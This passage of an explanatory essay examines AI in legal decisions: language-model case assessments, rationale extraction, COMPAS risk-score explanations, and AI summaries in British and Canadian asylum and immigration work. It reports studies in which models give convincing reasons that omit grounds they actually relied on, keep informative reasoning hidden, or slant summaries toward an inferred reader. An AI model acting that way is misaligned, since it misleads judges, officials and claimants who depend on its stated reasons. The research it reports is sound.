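The prompts' accuracy rates of 77% and 82% differed by a single case, since they represent 17 and 18 correct predictions out of 22. The expert's description gave the students better reasons to read, but the predictions were no more accurate than answering "violation" every time. Across all 60 rated assessments, those with a correct prediction scored 4.27 on average and those with a wrong one scored 4.20. A judge who found one of these drafts thorough could infer almost nothing from that about whether its conclusion matched the court's.

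The sample is too small to rule out a modest link between ratings and correct predictions. The correlation was 0.08. If the 60 assessments were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about −0.18 to 0.33, but they come from only 22 cases, so the true uncertainty is larger. Most ratings were also near the top of the scale, which would make any link harder to detect. The students' ratings were usually within a point of each other, but with scores so tightly bunched, this would often have happened by chance.

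A prediction that differs from the court's decision is not always a legal mistake, because the court had the parties' arguments and the model did not. The model may also have matched some decisions by recalling them, since about half the cases came out before its knowledge cut-off and could have been in its training data.

The team's close reading of one case, *Tergek v. Türkiye*, is more informative than the averages. The case concerned printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners. Given the expert's description of the steps, the model wrote that the facts strongly supported a finding that the interference was unlawful. That finding would have been enough for a violation, but the model did not draw that conclusion and went on to the remaining steps. It also relied on a ruling by a lower Turkish court that Türkiye's Constitutional Court had overturned. And it missed that prison staff could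 not reasonably check large numbers of copies for hidden messages, the practical point that persuaded the European court.

A lawyer who knew the file could catch these faults, but the draft would not look careless. GPT-5.4 cited about 21 paragraphs of the facts per case, compared with about 13 for the court, and every paragraph it cited existed. A clerk who checked the references might well trust the draft more as a result.

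The study could not test whether the assessments were faithful. OpenAI charged for an average of 1,700 to 3,500 tokens (words or parts of words) of internal reasoning per case, depending on the prompt, but did not release the text. The visible assessments were 1,000 to 1,300 tokens long. OpenAI's system can return a short summary of the internal reasoning, but the summary was empty in half the cases with the unguided prompt. The hint experiments in *Lie to Me* found that models disclosed more in their thinking text than in their answers, so a court that used GPT-5.4 might never see the more informative text.

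Raina and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to grade the assessments. The models agreed with one another much more than the students did, but their scores correlated only weakly with the students' average. Noise in the students' scores may explain part of the mismatch. Even so, a court that asked a second model to check a draft could get consistent grades that don't reflect trained readers' judgments.

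### Extracting the passages behind a prediction

Researchers can also look for the parts of a file on which a model's prediction depends, without having the model write reasons. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) did this with cases from the same court in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*. They trained LEGAL-BERT, an older type of model that classifies text but does not write it, to predict whether the court had found a violation. They then used two techniques, MaRC and ISR, to extract the fragments of text that mattered most to each prediction.

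The team scored the fragments for faithfulness in two ways, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Suppose the classifier is 90% confident of a violation with the full text and 50% confident with a blank page, a gap of 40 points. If it is 80% confident with the fragments alone, they recover 30 of the 40 points, so their sufficiency is 0.75. If it is 60% confident with everything except the fragments, removing them lowers its confidence by 30 points, so their comprehensiveness is also 0.75.

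MaRC scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, well above the 0.25 and 0.45 scored by randomly chosen fragments. ISR did well on comprehensiveness, at 0.62, but its sufficiency score of 0.28 was close to the random level.

A legal expert then read the fragments from ten cases in which the court had found a violation, and judged whether each case's fragments supported that outcome and whether they were sufficient to reach it. ISR's fragments failed both tests in nine cases and MaRC's in seven. Many fragments were barely intelligible, such as "the city . 6 . on an", which ISR extracted from a Russian case about a flat in Moscow. A second lawyer marked passages in the same ten cases, choosing whole paragraphs or long continuous sections that kept the order of events.

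The fragments may be faithful, in which case the classifier does rely on scraps of text with no legal meaning. The explanation would then be the reverse of Ms Bakker's letter about the stairs, because it would be true to the grounds of the decision but unconvincing. Alternatively, the techniques may have failed. A text with passages removed is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's confidence may fall because the input is unfamiliar, not because the missing passages were important. A further test, which removed text and retrained the classifier, ranked ISR above MaRC but neither of them first. The faithfulness scores are therefore less reliable than they appear.

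The expert also saw the fragments without the context that a lawyer reading the full judgment would have. The sample is only ten cases, because expert reading is expensive. But whichever account is right, if a court published such fragments as an explanation, they would give a losing party little to use in challenging the decision.

Namazov and colleagues found a separate problem in the data earlier researchers had used. In one training set, only 652 of the 3,549 cases labelled "no violation" belonged there. Most of the rest were cases the court had declared inadmissible, so it had never decided whether there was a violation. Older accuracy figures for this court may therefore partly measure how well a model reproduces labelling errors.

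### Wrong grounds for a right verdict

*Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined how language models reach correct answers. In its main example, Andy chases Charlie with an axe, bites him and injures him slightly. Bob then hits Charlie with a shovel, and Charlie dies. The model correctly gives assault as the verdict for Andy.

To find out which phrases contributed to the verdict, the team hid them in every possible combination and recorded the model's score for "assault" each time. Ten phrases give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions. From these scores the researchers calculated how much each combination of phrases adds beyond its parts. Suppose the score is 0 with both "chased" and "with an axe" hidden, 1 with either phrase visible alone, and 3 with both visible:

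3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1

The combination itself then contributes 1. The same subtraction applies to larger groups, and another type of term covers cases where any one of several phrases is enough. Most terms are close to zero, and the team keeps only the large ones.

Sixteen legal experts and volunteers sorted the phrases in advance as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. For Andy's verdict, the chase and the axe are relevant, the time of day is irrelevant, and the shovel and the death are forbidden because they concern Bob. A combination whose phrases must all be present counts as reliable if it contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden one. The model's score for Andy drew on the relevant phrases, but also on the shovel and the death. The team judged that over half of the combinations it found in the models represented clearly unreasonable or incorrect grounds, including other people's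 acts, irrelevant phrases and the identity of the people involved.

Suppose such a model explained that Andy had committed assault because he chased Charlie with an axe and injured him. Those reasons would be convincing, legally adequate and correct, but they would leave out the influence of the shovel. The omission would not wrong Andy, but the same hidden influence could lead to a wrong decision against a later defendant who did much less than someone standing beside him.

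Because the method hides phrases together as well as separately, it can also reveal two grounds that are each sufficient on their own, which a test of one factor at a time would miss. But testing every combination of 20 phrases would require more than a million versions of the text.

The study's figure of over half depends on how one interprets the terms. With one term for every combination, the sum can reproduce any list of 1,024 scores exactly, including those of a model that answers at random. The exact fit therefore shows how the score changes when phrases are removed, but it does not prove that the model reasons with those combinations. However, Chen and colleagues also argue that a small number of terms is usually enough. Some of the experts' labels are also open to dispute. For example, if Andy and Bob had planned the attack together, Bob's shovel could well matter to Andy's liability.

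### Putting the sentence and the reasons in one test

None of these four studies changed a legally irrelevant fact and then checked whether the written reasons mentioned it. Hu and colleagues changed the facts but did not allow written reasons, while Raina and colleagues graded the reasons but varied only the prompt. The claim that a model's sentencing reasons would conceal the effect of a defendant's poverty is therefore an inference from separate findings.

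This inference is reasonable because irrelevant facts did shift sentences in JudiFair, mostly by modest amounts, and small effects were the most likely to go unmentioned in the loan and hiring experiments. But some of the JudiFair effects might shrink or grow if the model had to give reasons. Those reasons might also be more likely to mention a defendant's wealth in a sentencing decision, where courts do discuss personal circumstances, than an applicant's religion in a loan decision.

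The missing experiment would not be hard to run. A researcher could take pairs of JudiFair cases that differ only in the defendant's savings, ask a current model to sentence the defendant and give reasons, and run each version perhaps 20 times. She would then check how often the reasons mention the savings in pairs where the average sentence differs. She should also check whether the model describes an unchanged fact, such as an earlier conviction, as more serious in one version, as happened with the debt ratio in the loan example.

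Comparing the quality of the reasons between the two versions needs more care. Suppose graders score each text out of 5, and the defendant's savings make no difference to quality. Because of random variation, the richer defendant's reasons score half a point higher in half the pairs and half a point lower in the others, so the average difference is zero. But if the researcher averages the absolute differences, she gets 0.5. A test of whether that figure exceeds zero will be highly significant because of noise alone, since absolute differences can't be negative. She would need to compare the figure with the absolute difference between two runs on an identical file.

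## Do explanations of risk scores reveal whether the scores are biased?

A language model can write out reasons for a criminal sentence, but a risk score is only a number, so anyone who wants reasons for it has to produce them separately. In the United States, the best-known scores for reoffending come from COMPAS, a commercial tool that draws on a defendant's criminal file and an interview. Judges may see the scores when they decide on bail. At sentencing, they receive them in the presentence report, a background report that the court orders on a convicted defendant. The report shows the scores as three bars, for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending, each on a scale from one to ten.

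### What Eric Loomis could check

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) concerned a man accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. He scored high on all three risk measures in COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool. The presentence report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, but the prosecutor cited them anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to a total of eleven years, six of them in confinement.

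Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose workings he could not see. Northpointe, the developer, treated the formula as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighed the factors. The court answered that he could check the inputs, because the report listed 21 questions with their answers. One answer listed 12 previous arrests. Loomis could have disputed that number, but he could not find out how much an arrest added to his score, or whether the twelfth counted as much as the first.

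Even the role of gender was unclear. Loomis believed COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state replied that the tool only compared each defendant with others of the same sex. The court upheld the use of gender without deciding who was right. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The court had refused Northpointe's offer of a brief about the tool.

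The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS when they divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, or set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor on supervision. Any presentence report that contains a score must also carry five warnings:

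1. The developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and determines scores.
2. The scores rest on group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals.
3. Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
4. The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
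5. The developer made it for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The warning about minority offenders is of little use to a judge because it includes no estimate of how large the error might be. She can't tell whether to treat a black defendant's score of eight as a seven or a five.

The court also required judges to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. That explanation shows whether those factors would be enough to justify the sentence, but not whether the score affected it. The trial judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. He may well have been right, since Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if nobody had mentioned the score. But nobody could rerun the hearing without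 the score, and it is hard to tell from what people say later how much they relied on one.

### Imitating a score to explain it

Would Loomis have been better off with an explanation of his score? A researcher who can't open the formula, or can't make sense of it, can build a simple model that imitates it. The popular method LIME, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes it, works roughly like this for a defendant with 12 arrests:

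1. Make many altered copies of his file, with 11 arrests in one, say, and a different age in another.
2. Run every copy through the score.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the real file.
4. Fit a short formula that adds up a few features and comes as close as possible to the scores.
5. Read out the largest weights in that formula as the reasons.

LIME picks the copies at random, so a second run may produce somewhat different reasons. SHAP, the main alternative, takes the difference between this defendant's score and an average score and divides it among the features. Both give post-hoc explanations, meaning that they explain a score after the model has produced it.

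Fidelity is the share of cases in which an explanation model gives the same rating as the original model it imitates. If the two agree on 90 out of 100 defendants, fidelity is 90%. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the explanation is then wrong for one defendant in ten, and nobody can tell a particular defendant whether his explanation is wrong.

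Even an imitation that matched every rating might not reveal whether the original score is biased, because two models can reach the same ratings from different features. Rudin imagines a score that uses age and criminal history but not race. Since both are correlated with race, an imitation could match many of the score's ratings with the rule that a person will be arrested "because they are black", which would misdescribe how the score is calculated.

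She brings this objection against ProPublica, the news organisation that accused COMPAS of racial bias in 2016. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that the scores depended on race. COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so the weight on race may only reflect the linear model's poor fit for age and criminal history. The objection does not apply to another ProPublica finding, which the Wisconsin court cited, that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to receive a high rating that turned out to be wrong. This finding comes from comparing scores with outcomes, so it does not depend on a model that imitates COMPAS. Northpointe disputed ProPublica's analysis.

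### An accurate explanation that leaves out race

Two hypothetical men, Adams and Brown, are both 23 and have each committed ten minor drug offences. Adams lives in a mostly black neighbourhood that the police patrol heavily, and they have arrested him four times. Brown lives in a mostly white neighbourhood, and they have arrested him twice. A risk score gives one point for each arrest and two for being under 25, and a total of five or more means high risk. Adams gets six points and Brown gets four.

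| Explanation of the score | Adams | Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Prior arrests | +4 | +2 |
| Under 25 | +2 | +2 |
| Total | 6 (high) | 4 (not high) |

This explanation is completely faithful to the score. It omits race because the formula does, and a counterfactual test that changes only the race in Adams's file would leave his score at six. Yet he has two more points than Brown for the same conduct because of where the police were patrolling. Even a perfect explanation of the calculation cannot show this bias, because it entered before the calculation began.

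Comparing the score with later arrests may not expose the bias either. If both men reoffend at the same rate, the police will probably catch Adams more often, and his high rating will look correct. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) uses re-arrest within two years to test COMPAS, but stresses that re-arrest is a debatable measure of reoffending.

In this example, arrests are a proxy for race. A proxy is a feature that correlates with a protected attribute and can carry its effect. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that deleting the attribute from the data doesn't work, because other features encode the same information. Postcodes, surnames and occupations can all do this, according to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026),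 and a combination of features may reveal the attribute even when no single feature does. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (2023), researchers removed the sensitive features from a dataset, as well as the features strongly correlated with them, but a classifier could still predict the sensitive information from what was left.

An auditor also needs the protected attribute to find its proxies. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) proves a version of this in formal logic: if the background knowledge leaves out the protected attribute, the analysis cannot identify any proxy for it. An auditor who has only Adams's file and the formula sees a young man with four arrests. To find a proxy, she also needs to know who lives where and how heavily the police patrol each area.

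Even that may not be enough. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that observed data cannot establish whether an explanation is fair without assumptions about what causes what. The example of Adams and Brown depends on one such assumption, that they offended equally often. We can stipulate this in an invented case, but a court will rarely know how many offences a defendant committed without being caught.

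An explanation can also understate the role of race when the score does use it. In *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026), researchers altered COMPAS data so that a classifier would learn a racial bias. It rated one defendant medium risk, but the rating fell to low when they changed only his race to Caucasian. Race was the least prominent feature in the ordinary explanation of his rating, but the most prominent when the researchers asked why he was rated medium rather than low. That narrower question is closer to what a defendant at a bail hearing wants to know, which is why he is in the higher group rather than the lower one. However, this is a single example, and the researchers planted the bias.

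Earlier work had suggested that the form of an explanation affects which problems people notice. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and Zhang (2019) tested four kinds of explanation on more than 160 people. Some were better at exposing unfairness across the whole model, others were better at exposing unequal treatment in a particular case, and some made people more confident that the algorithm was fair.

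### Fidelity for different groups

A vendor that reports 95% fidelity is reporting an average, which can conceal a much lower figure for one group. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how far fidelity for the worst-served group fell below the average in four datasets. These are their results for LIME, in percentage points:

| What the model predicts | Groups compared | Logistic regression | Neural network |
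|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending | Race | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The alarming gap of 21.4 points comes from data on law students, but in the reoffending data, the explanations matched the model's output almost equally well for both racial groups. The explanations were also not always worse for the minority group. SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, because its values then reproduce the model's output exactly. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer features, as would be necessary for a list short enough to read out in court.

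A small gap is little evidence that the score is fair. The gap is zero for Adams and Brown because the explanation is perfect for both. But Balagopalan and colleagues found that the other features in all four datasets revealed which group a person belonged to, even in the reoffending data, which had only six variables.

They also proved that an imitation changes the disparity between two groups by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors. Errors with the same average size and direction in both groups therefore leave the disparity intact. Take a score that rates 50% of black defendants and 30% of white defendants as high risk. Suppose the imitation copies it perfectly except for a tenth of all black defendants, whom the score rates high and the imitation rates low. The imitation then rates 40% of black defendants as high risk, which halves the disparity from 20 points to 10.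 If the groups are the same size, it still agrees with the score on 95% of all defendants.

*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) tested six explanation methods. For each method, the quality of the explanations differed significantly by gender in 49 to 60% of the combinations of metric, model and dataset. SHAP and LIME were near the top of that range.

Using a language model to turn SHAP values into prose can add further errors. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), the most common mistake was a "plausible falsehood", a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the values. In one set of credit data, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour, although it sounds like a risk. Smaller models made these mistakes more often for some social groups because the features that triggered them were more common in those groups. The researchers found none of these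 group disparities in Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1. A court could therefore avoid much of this problem by using a better model, but even an accurate summary of Adams's explanation would still be about arrests and age.

### Six methods, one defendant

Different explanation methods can also give different reasons for the same rating. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to reproduce COMPAS's high and low ratings from seven features, including age, race and number of prior offences. They then applied six explanation methods to the network and compared how each pair of methods ranked the features. For 10 of the 15 pairs, the two rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that features near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other.

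Of 25 data scientists interviewed for one study, 21 had encountered conflicting explanations at work. In a separate study, the same researchers showed participants conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. A defence lawyer is unlikely to be able to choose between conflicting explanations if specialists cannot.

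*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) replies that many of these conflicts are not errors, because the methods calculate different things. Suppose a score rises by one point per arrest but stops at ten, and a man has 12 arrests. A method that measures the effect of one more or one fewer arrest would show no effect, while a method that compares him with the average defendant would attribute most of his score to arrests. Both results would be correct. On this view, disagreement points to a fault only if the results are supposed to measure the same thing, for instance if one method gives different rankings on two runs.

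The reply is mathematically convincing, but it helps the defendant only if someone tells him which question the explanation answers. A judge would be badly mistaken to conclude from the first result that arrests had played no part.

Explanations can also disagree when the method stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared SHAP explanations of different models that made identical predictions and found that the explanations differed. Two rival tools could therefore give a defendant the same rating but different reasons for it. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), researchers trained models so that explanation methods would agree more often. That would spare users some confusion, but the methods could all rank Adams's arrests as the most important factor and still leave out the patrols. Someone could also deliberately design explanations to make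 a biased score look unbiased.

### Scores that a defendant can work out by hand

Rudin's answer is to stop imitating complicated scores and use simple ones. She describes a rule list that predicts arrest within two years for three groups of people:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm found the rules, but a defendant can apply them to himself in a few seconds. They need no separate explanation because they are the calculation.

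Simple scores also reduce the risk of clerical mistakes, which Rudin reports have sometimes determined bail decisions. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Judges can also see what a simple score leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and she suspects that many judges don't know this.

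Cynthia Rudin proposes that the law should forbid black-box models in some high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. She doubts that a right to an explanation is enough, since it may be unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate. Interpretable models take time and expertise to build, and companies would lose income from selling secret ones. But Rudin has not yet met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, and she thinks COMPAS, the risk-scoring tool used in Eric Loomis's sentencing, would be interpretable if Northpointe published it. If she is right, Loomis's problem was secrecy, and seeing the formula would have helped him more than an approximate explanation from a tool such as LIME.

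Publishing the formula would not remove the bias in the data. Rudin's paper includes a points score that predicts arrest within three years of release, and three of its five items count prior arrests. A 22-year-old with one ordinary arrest gets one point, for his age, and a predicted risk of 50.0%. A second arrest adds a point and raises the risk to 73.1%. Heavy police patrols will tend to bring the second arrest, and therefore the higher score, sooner.

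Any model trained on such records, even a simple one, can learn this pattern. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) used three statistical methods to estimate racial bias in the COMPAS dataset itself, with results from 12 to 19%. The paper calls this evidence causal because it controls for the other variables. That is a strong claim, because the dataset, like other court records, can't include everything that affects an arrest.

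Rudin claims only that bias is easier to detect and debate in an interpretable model, and she is probably right. A lawyer who has the points score can see that the second arrest added 23 percentage points, and can ask the judge to consider how that arrest came about. Loomis's lawyer could not have said how much an arrest affected his COMPAS score. But to show that a client's arrest reflected heavier policing and not more offending, a lawyer would still need evidence about the police, which no explanation of the score contains.

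## How do errors in the file get past the person who signs?

A defendant who doubts the arrest count behind his risk score can compare that number with his record. A summary of a long file is harder to check, because nothing on the page shows what it has left out. Some officials who decide asylum, immigration and benefits claims have worked with such summaries. The British and Canadian governments stress that a human still makes the decision, but that human may be relying on an incomplete summary.

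### One missing date

Ms Haddad, an invented asylum seeker, says in her interview that the police in her country detained her twice. On 5 March 2023 they beat her and let her go the next day. On 14 June they detained her again for three weeks, but did not hurt her. She hands in a letter from a clinic that treated her for broken ribs on 8 March. Her account is consistent and the letter supports it.

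The official who decides the claim was not at the interview, and the transcript is 50 pages long.

1. A language model summarises the transcript: "Police detained the claimant twice after demonstrations and beat her in custody. They held her for three weeks from 14 June 2023." Both sentences are true, but the date of the first detention is missing.
2. The official reads the summary and then the clinic's letter. The treatment seems to have come three months before the beating.
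3. She decides that the account is not credible, and asks the model to draft reasons from the summary and the letter.
4. She checks the draft against both documents, finds support for every sentence, and signs.

The reasons Ms Haddad receives might read: "The claimant states that police beat her in custody. The only date she gives for a detention is 14 June 2023, yet a clinic treated her injuries on 8 March. She has not explained how the treatment could precede the beating. This discrepancy concerns the central event of her claim, and I do not accept her account of it."

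The logic is sound. If Ms Haddad had given only the June date, the official would have had a fair reason to doubt her. The mistake is in the second sentence, which treats a gap in the summary as a gap in what she said. She gave more than one date, but the summary contains only one.

The official cannot find this mistake by checking the draft against the summary, because the mistake came from the summary. A second official with the same papers would probably approve the draft too, as would another language model. Page 9 of the transcript, where she gives the March date, would reveal the mistake, but nothing in the draft gives the official a reason to look there. To be sure of finding it, the official would have to read the whole interview, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

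These reasons are convincing and faithful, since the official did refuse the claim because of the dates. A counterfactual test like the one Arcuschin and colleagues ran on loan applications would reveal no hidden factor. But the reasons are wrong, even though everyone involved may be acting in good faith.

Unlike the official, Ms Haddad knows what she said. If she can get the transcript and find a lawyer before the appeal deadline, she can point to page 9. But the same omission could easily have produced a draft that said only that her account was "vague and lacking in detail". She would then be much worse off, because she would have no particular statement to disprove.

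### What the Home Office measured

In 2024 the Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims, piloted a tool that uses a language model to summarise interviews but does not draft decisions. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week phases. Sixty decision-makers used the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, and in each phase another 15 worked without it.

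| What the Home Office looked at | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the summaries | Technical specialists checked all of them before use | 9% inaccurate or incomplete |
| Time spent reviewing the transcript | Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without | 23 minutes less per case (32%) |
| Quality of the decisions | The department's quality assessors reviewed a sample | Similar with and without the tool |
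| Over-reliance on the summaries | Interviews with 11 users | Nobody felt that a summary had influenced a decision |

Going by the two percentages, reviewing an interview transcript took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. The officials in the pilot therefore still spent most of the usual time on the review, and may have caught mistakes that a busier official would miss.

The specialists removed the defective 9% of summaries before any decision-maker saw them, and those cases went ahead in the ordinary way. The finding that decisions were of similar quality therefore applies to summaries that had passed an expert check. It provides little evidence about what happens when a summary like Ms Haddad's reaches an official. A department that used the tool without the specialists would have to expect some defective summaries in its files, while keeping the specialists would use up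 some of the time saved.

The evaluation's published figures also do not separate serious defects from minor ones. A misspelt town and a missing arrest could both make a summary inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office did not measure how often officials misread or forget something when they work from the transcript alone, so nobody can tell whether 9% is worse than the ordinary rate of human error.

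The evidence on users' opinions is thin. The reported survey results come from 26 people in the first phase, because the Home Office left out the second phase, which had only six replies. Of the 26, 77% thought the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information, and 23% (six people) were not fully confident in the information it gave. The designers left page references out of the summaries to keep the pilot technically simple, and some users said they saved little time as a result.

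A second tool in the same evaluation, which searches the government's information on asylum seekers' home countries, did supply references. Users reported that it gave sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries, and they had to open the full document before relying on it. These references help an official verify what a summary contains, but they would have been less help with Ms Haddad's missing date, because a summary gives no reference for something it leaves out.

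Some claimants may face a higher risk of error than others. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, warns that summarising interviews with people whose first language is not English adds risks of inaccuracy and misinterpretation. In the pilot, the Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but it acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test every group, so the pilot can't settle whether some groups face a higher risk.

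It is also unclear how soon the tool will affect real claims. Open Rights Group reported that the tool was about to enter service, but the Home Office says it has not yet put the tool into operational use, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. The minister's written answer of March 2026 in *Asylum* (Norris, 2026) refers to pilots of both tools.

### The same judgment, summarised for different readers

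A summary leaves out most of its source, so the choice of what to keep matters even when no single omission is a mistake. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, tested whether that choice depends on who the reader is. They had two models, OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in criminal and half in private law. Each model summarised each decision four times. One prompt named no reader, and the other three told the model it was a judge, a lawyer for one side, or a lawyer for the other.

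The criminal decisions averaged 2,940 words, and o1's summaries of them for a judge averaged 380. Roughly seven words in eight had to go.

In a preliminary test of o1, another model compared each summary with one that experts had written for a Swiss law blog. It looked for legal points that the blog included and the summary did not, and gave a bias score from 0 to 10. These are the estimated averages:

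| Role in the prompt | Bias score |
|---|---|
| Judge | 6.48 |
| Prosecutor | 6.63 |
| Defence lawyer | 6.96 |
| Claimant's lawyer (private law) | 6.99 |
| Respondent's lawyer (private law) | 7.05 |

The scores hardly changed when o1 summarised the same case again for the same role, so the differences between roles are unlikely to be due to chance. But the differences are small, and even the judge's version scored 6.48. The scale is better for ranking the summaries than for measuring how biased each one was, particularly since the blog's writers also had to choose what to include.

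The prompts differed in more than the role. The researchers told the lawyers to set out the arguments that supported their client and to rebut likely counterarguments, so they were partly asking for a slanted summary. They gave judges and prosecutors nearly the same instructions, which were to summarise the facts and then the legal argument, but also told prosecutors to pay attention to facts on both sides. The gap between judges and prosecutors was slight, about 0.15 points, and is the best indication of the effect of the role alone.

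The main part of the study measured slant more directly. A model listed the facts in each judgment, labelled them as favourable, unfavourable or neutral for one side, and checked which of them each summary contained. If a summary kept 8 of 10 facts that favoured the defence and 5 of 10 that did not, its score would be 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 in the defence's favour. Cho and colleagues report that, on this measure, summaries tended to favour the assigned role even when the prompt asked for balance. The pattern was clearer for facts than for the court's legal reasoning, where the results varied more with the model and the case.

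A lawyer who asks for a partisan summary knows it is partisan. The researchers worry more about a model that infers the reader's role from earlier conversations and adjusts the summary without being asked. An official in a unit that refuses most claims might then receive summaries that emphasize inconsistencies. The study did not test this, and its sources were finished judgments, in which a court has already sorted the facts. An interview transcript is messier and gives a model more to choose from. If the effect does carry over, it would be hard to notice in a single case, because every sentence in the summary could be accurate.

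### Refusals that do not fit the file

In February 2026 the Canadian immigration department, IRCC, refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a health scientist. She has a doctorate in the immunology of ageing and was working at McMaster University, according to Powell's (2026) newspaper column on immigration. IRCC's refusal letter said her duties did not match the Canadian work experience she was claiming. It described them as wiring control circuits, building robot panels, and programming, according to The Gleaner (2026), which relies on Toronto Star reporting. She had never done such work or claimed to have done it.

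The letter disclosed that the department had used generative AI in processing the application and said that an officer had verified all the generated content. The same disclaimer said that the AI had not made or recommended the decision, according to a post by the Slashdot user haroldbasset (2026).

Press accounts offer two explanations for the duties and do not establish which is right. One, from haroldbasset, is that a language model invented them. According to Moving2Canada (2026), an immigration advice site, the department instead referred to a different occupation code from the one on her application. Canada classifies jobs by code, and each code comes with a description of typical duties. If someone or something entered the wrong code, the duties could be an accurate description of another person's job.

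On either account, the officer's check did not catch the error. Anyone who compared the letter with the application should have noticed that the applicant was an immunologist and did not build robot panels. The officer may have checked only that the duties in the letter matched those in the department's notes, and that check would have passed even though the reasons were wrong. The same failure occurred in Ms Haddad's case, but here the false premise was absurd enough for the applicant to spot at once.

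The department's public statements do not rule out this kind of error. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, an official briefing note from 2025, says that officers make all refusals after a thorough review and that IRCC does not allow generative AI to support decisions on applications. In 2026 the immigration minister's press secretary told The Canadian Press that AI generates summaries for officers but plays no role in decisions, as reported in Global News' *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog*. The summaries may come from simpler software, which would fit the 2025 rule, or the rule may have changed. In either case, a summary that supplies the facts for a refusal plays a role in the decision, even if an officer signs it.

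Immigration lawyers told the same news agency that refusals have become worse as the department has automated more of its work. One lawyer's client was refused a visitor visa because of her family ties in Canada. Her partner is Canadian, but her children and the rest of her family live in the Philippines. The lawyer took this as a sign that nobody had read the file properly. She may be right, although a hurried officer could make the same mistake without software. Global News also reports that the department denies technology is to blame for the growing number of court challenges.

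Blaming software can distract from a false premise. In *Haghshenas v Canada*, an applicant argued that AI had helped decide his work permit refusal through Chinook, a program that displays application data for officers. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* explains that the court rejected this argument because the evidence showed that a visa officer had made the decision. IRCC also maintains that Chinook contains no AI. But an officer can make a decision herself and still rely on false information, so an applicant in Dr Adé's position would do better to challenge that information than to argue about who decided.

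Invented material can also appear in reasons without any sign of AI. In November 2026 Canada's Federal Court overturned a tribunal's decision to take away a man's refugee status. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that the tribunal had quoted the court as saying that Canadian courts had "consistently held that criminal harassment is a serious non-political crime". The judge could find no such statement in the court's rulings. The quotation mattered because the tribunal had to decide whether the crime was serious.

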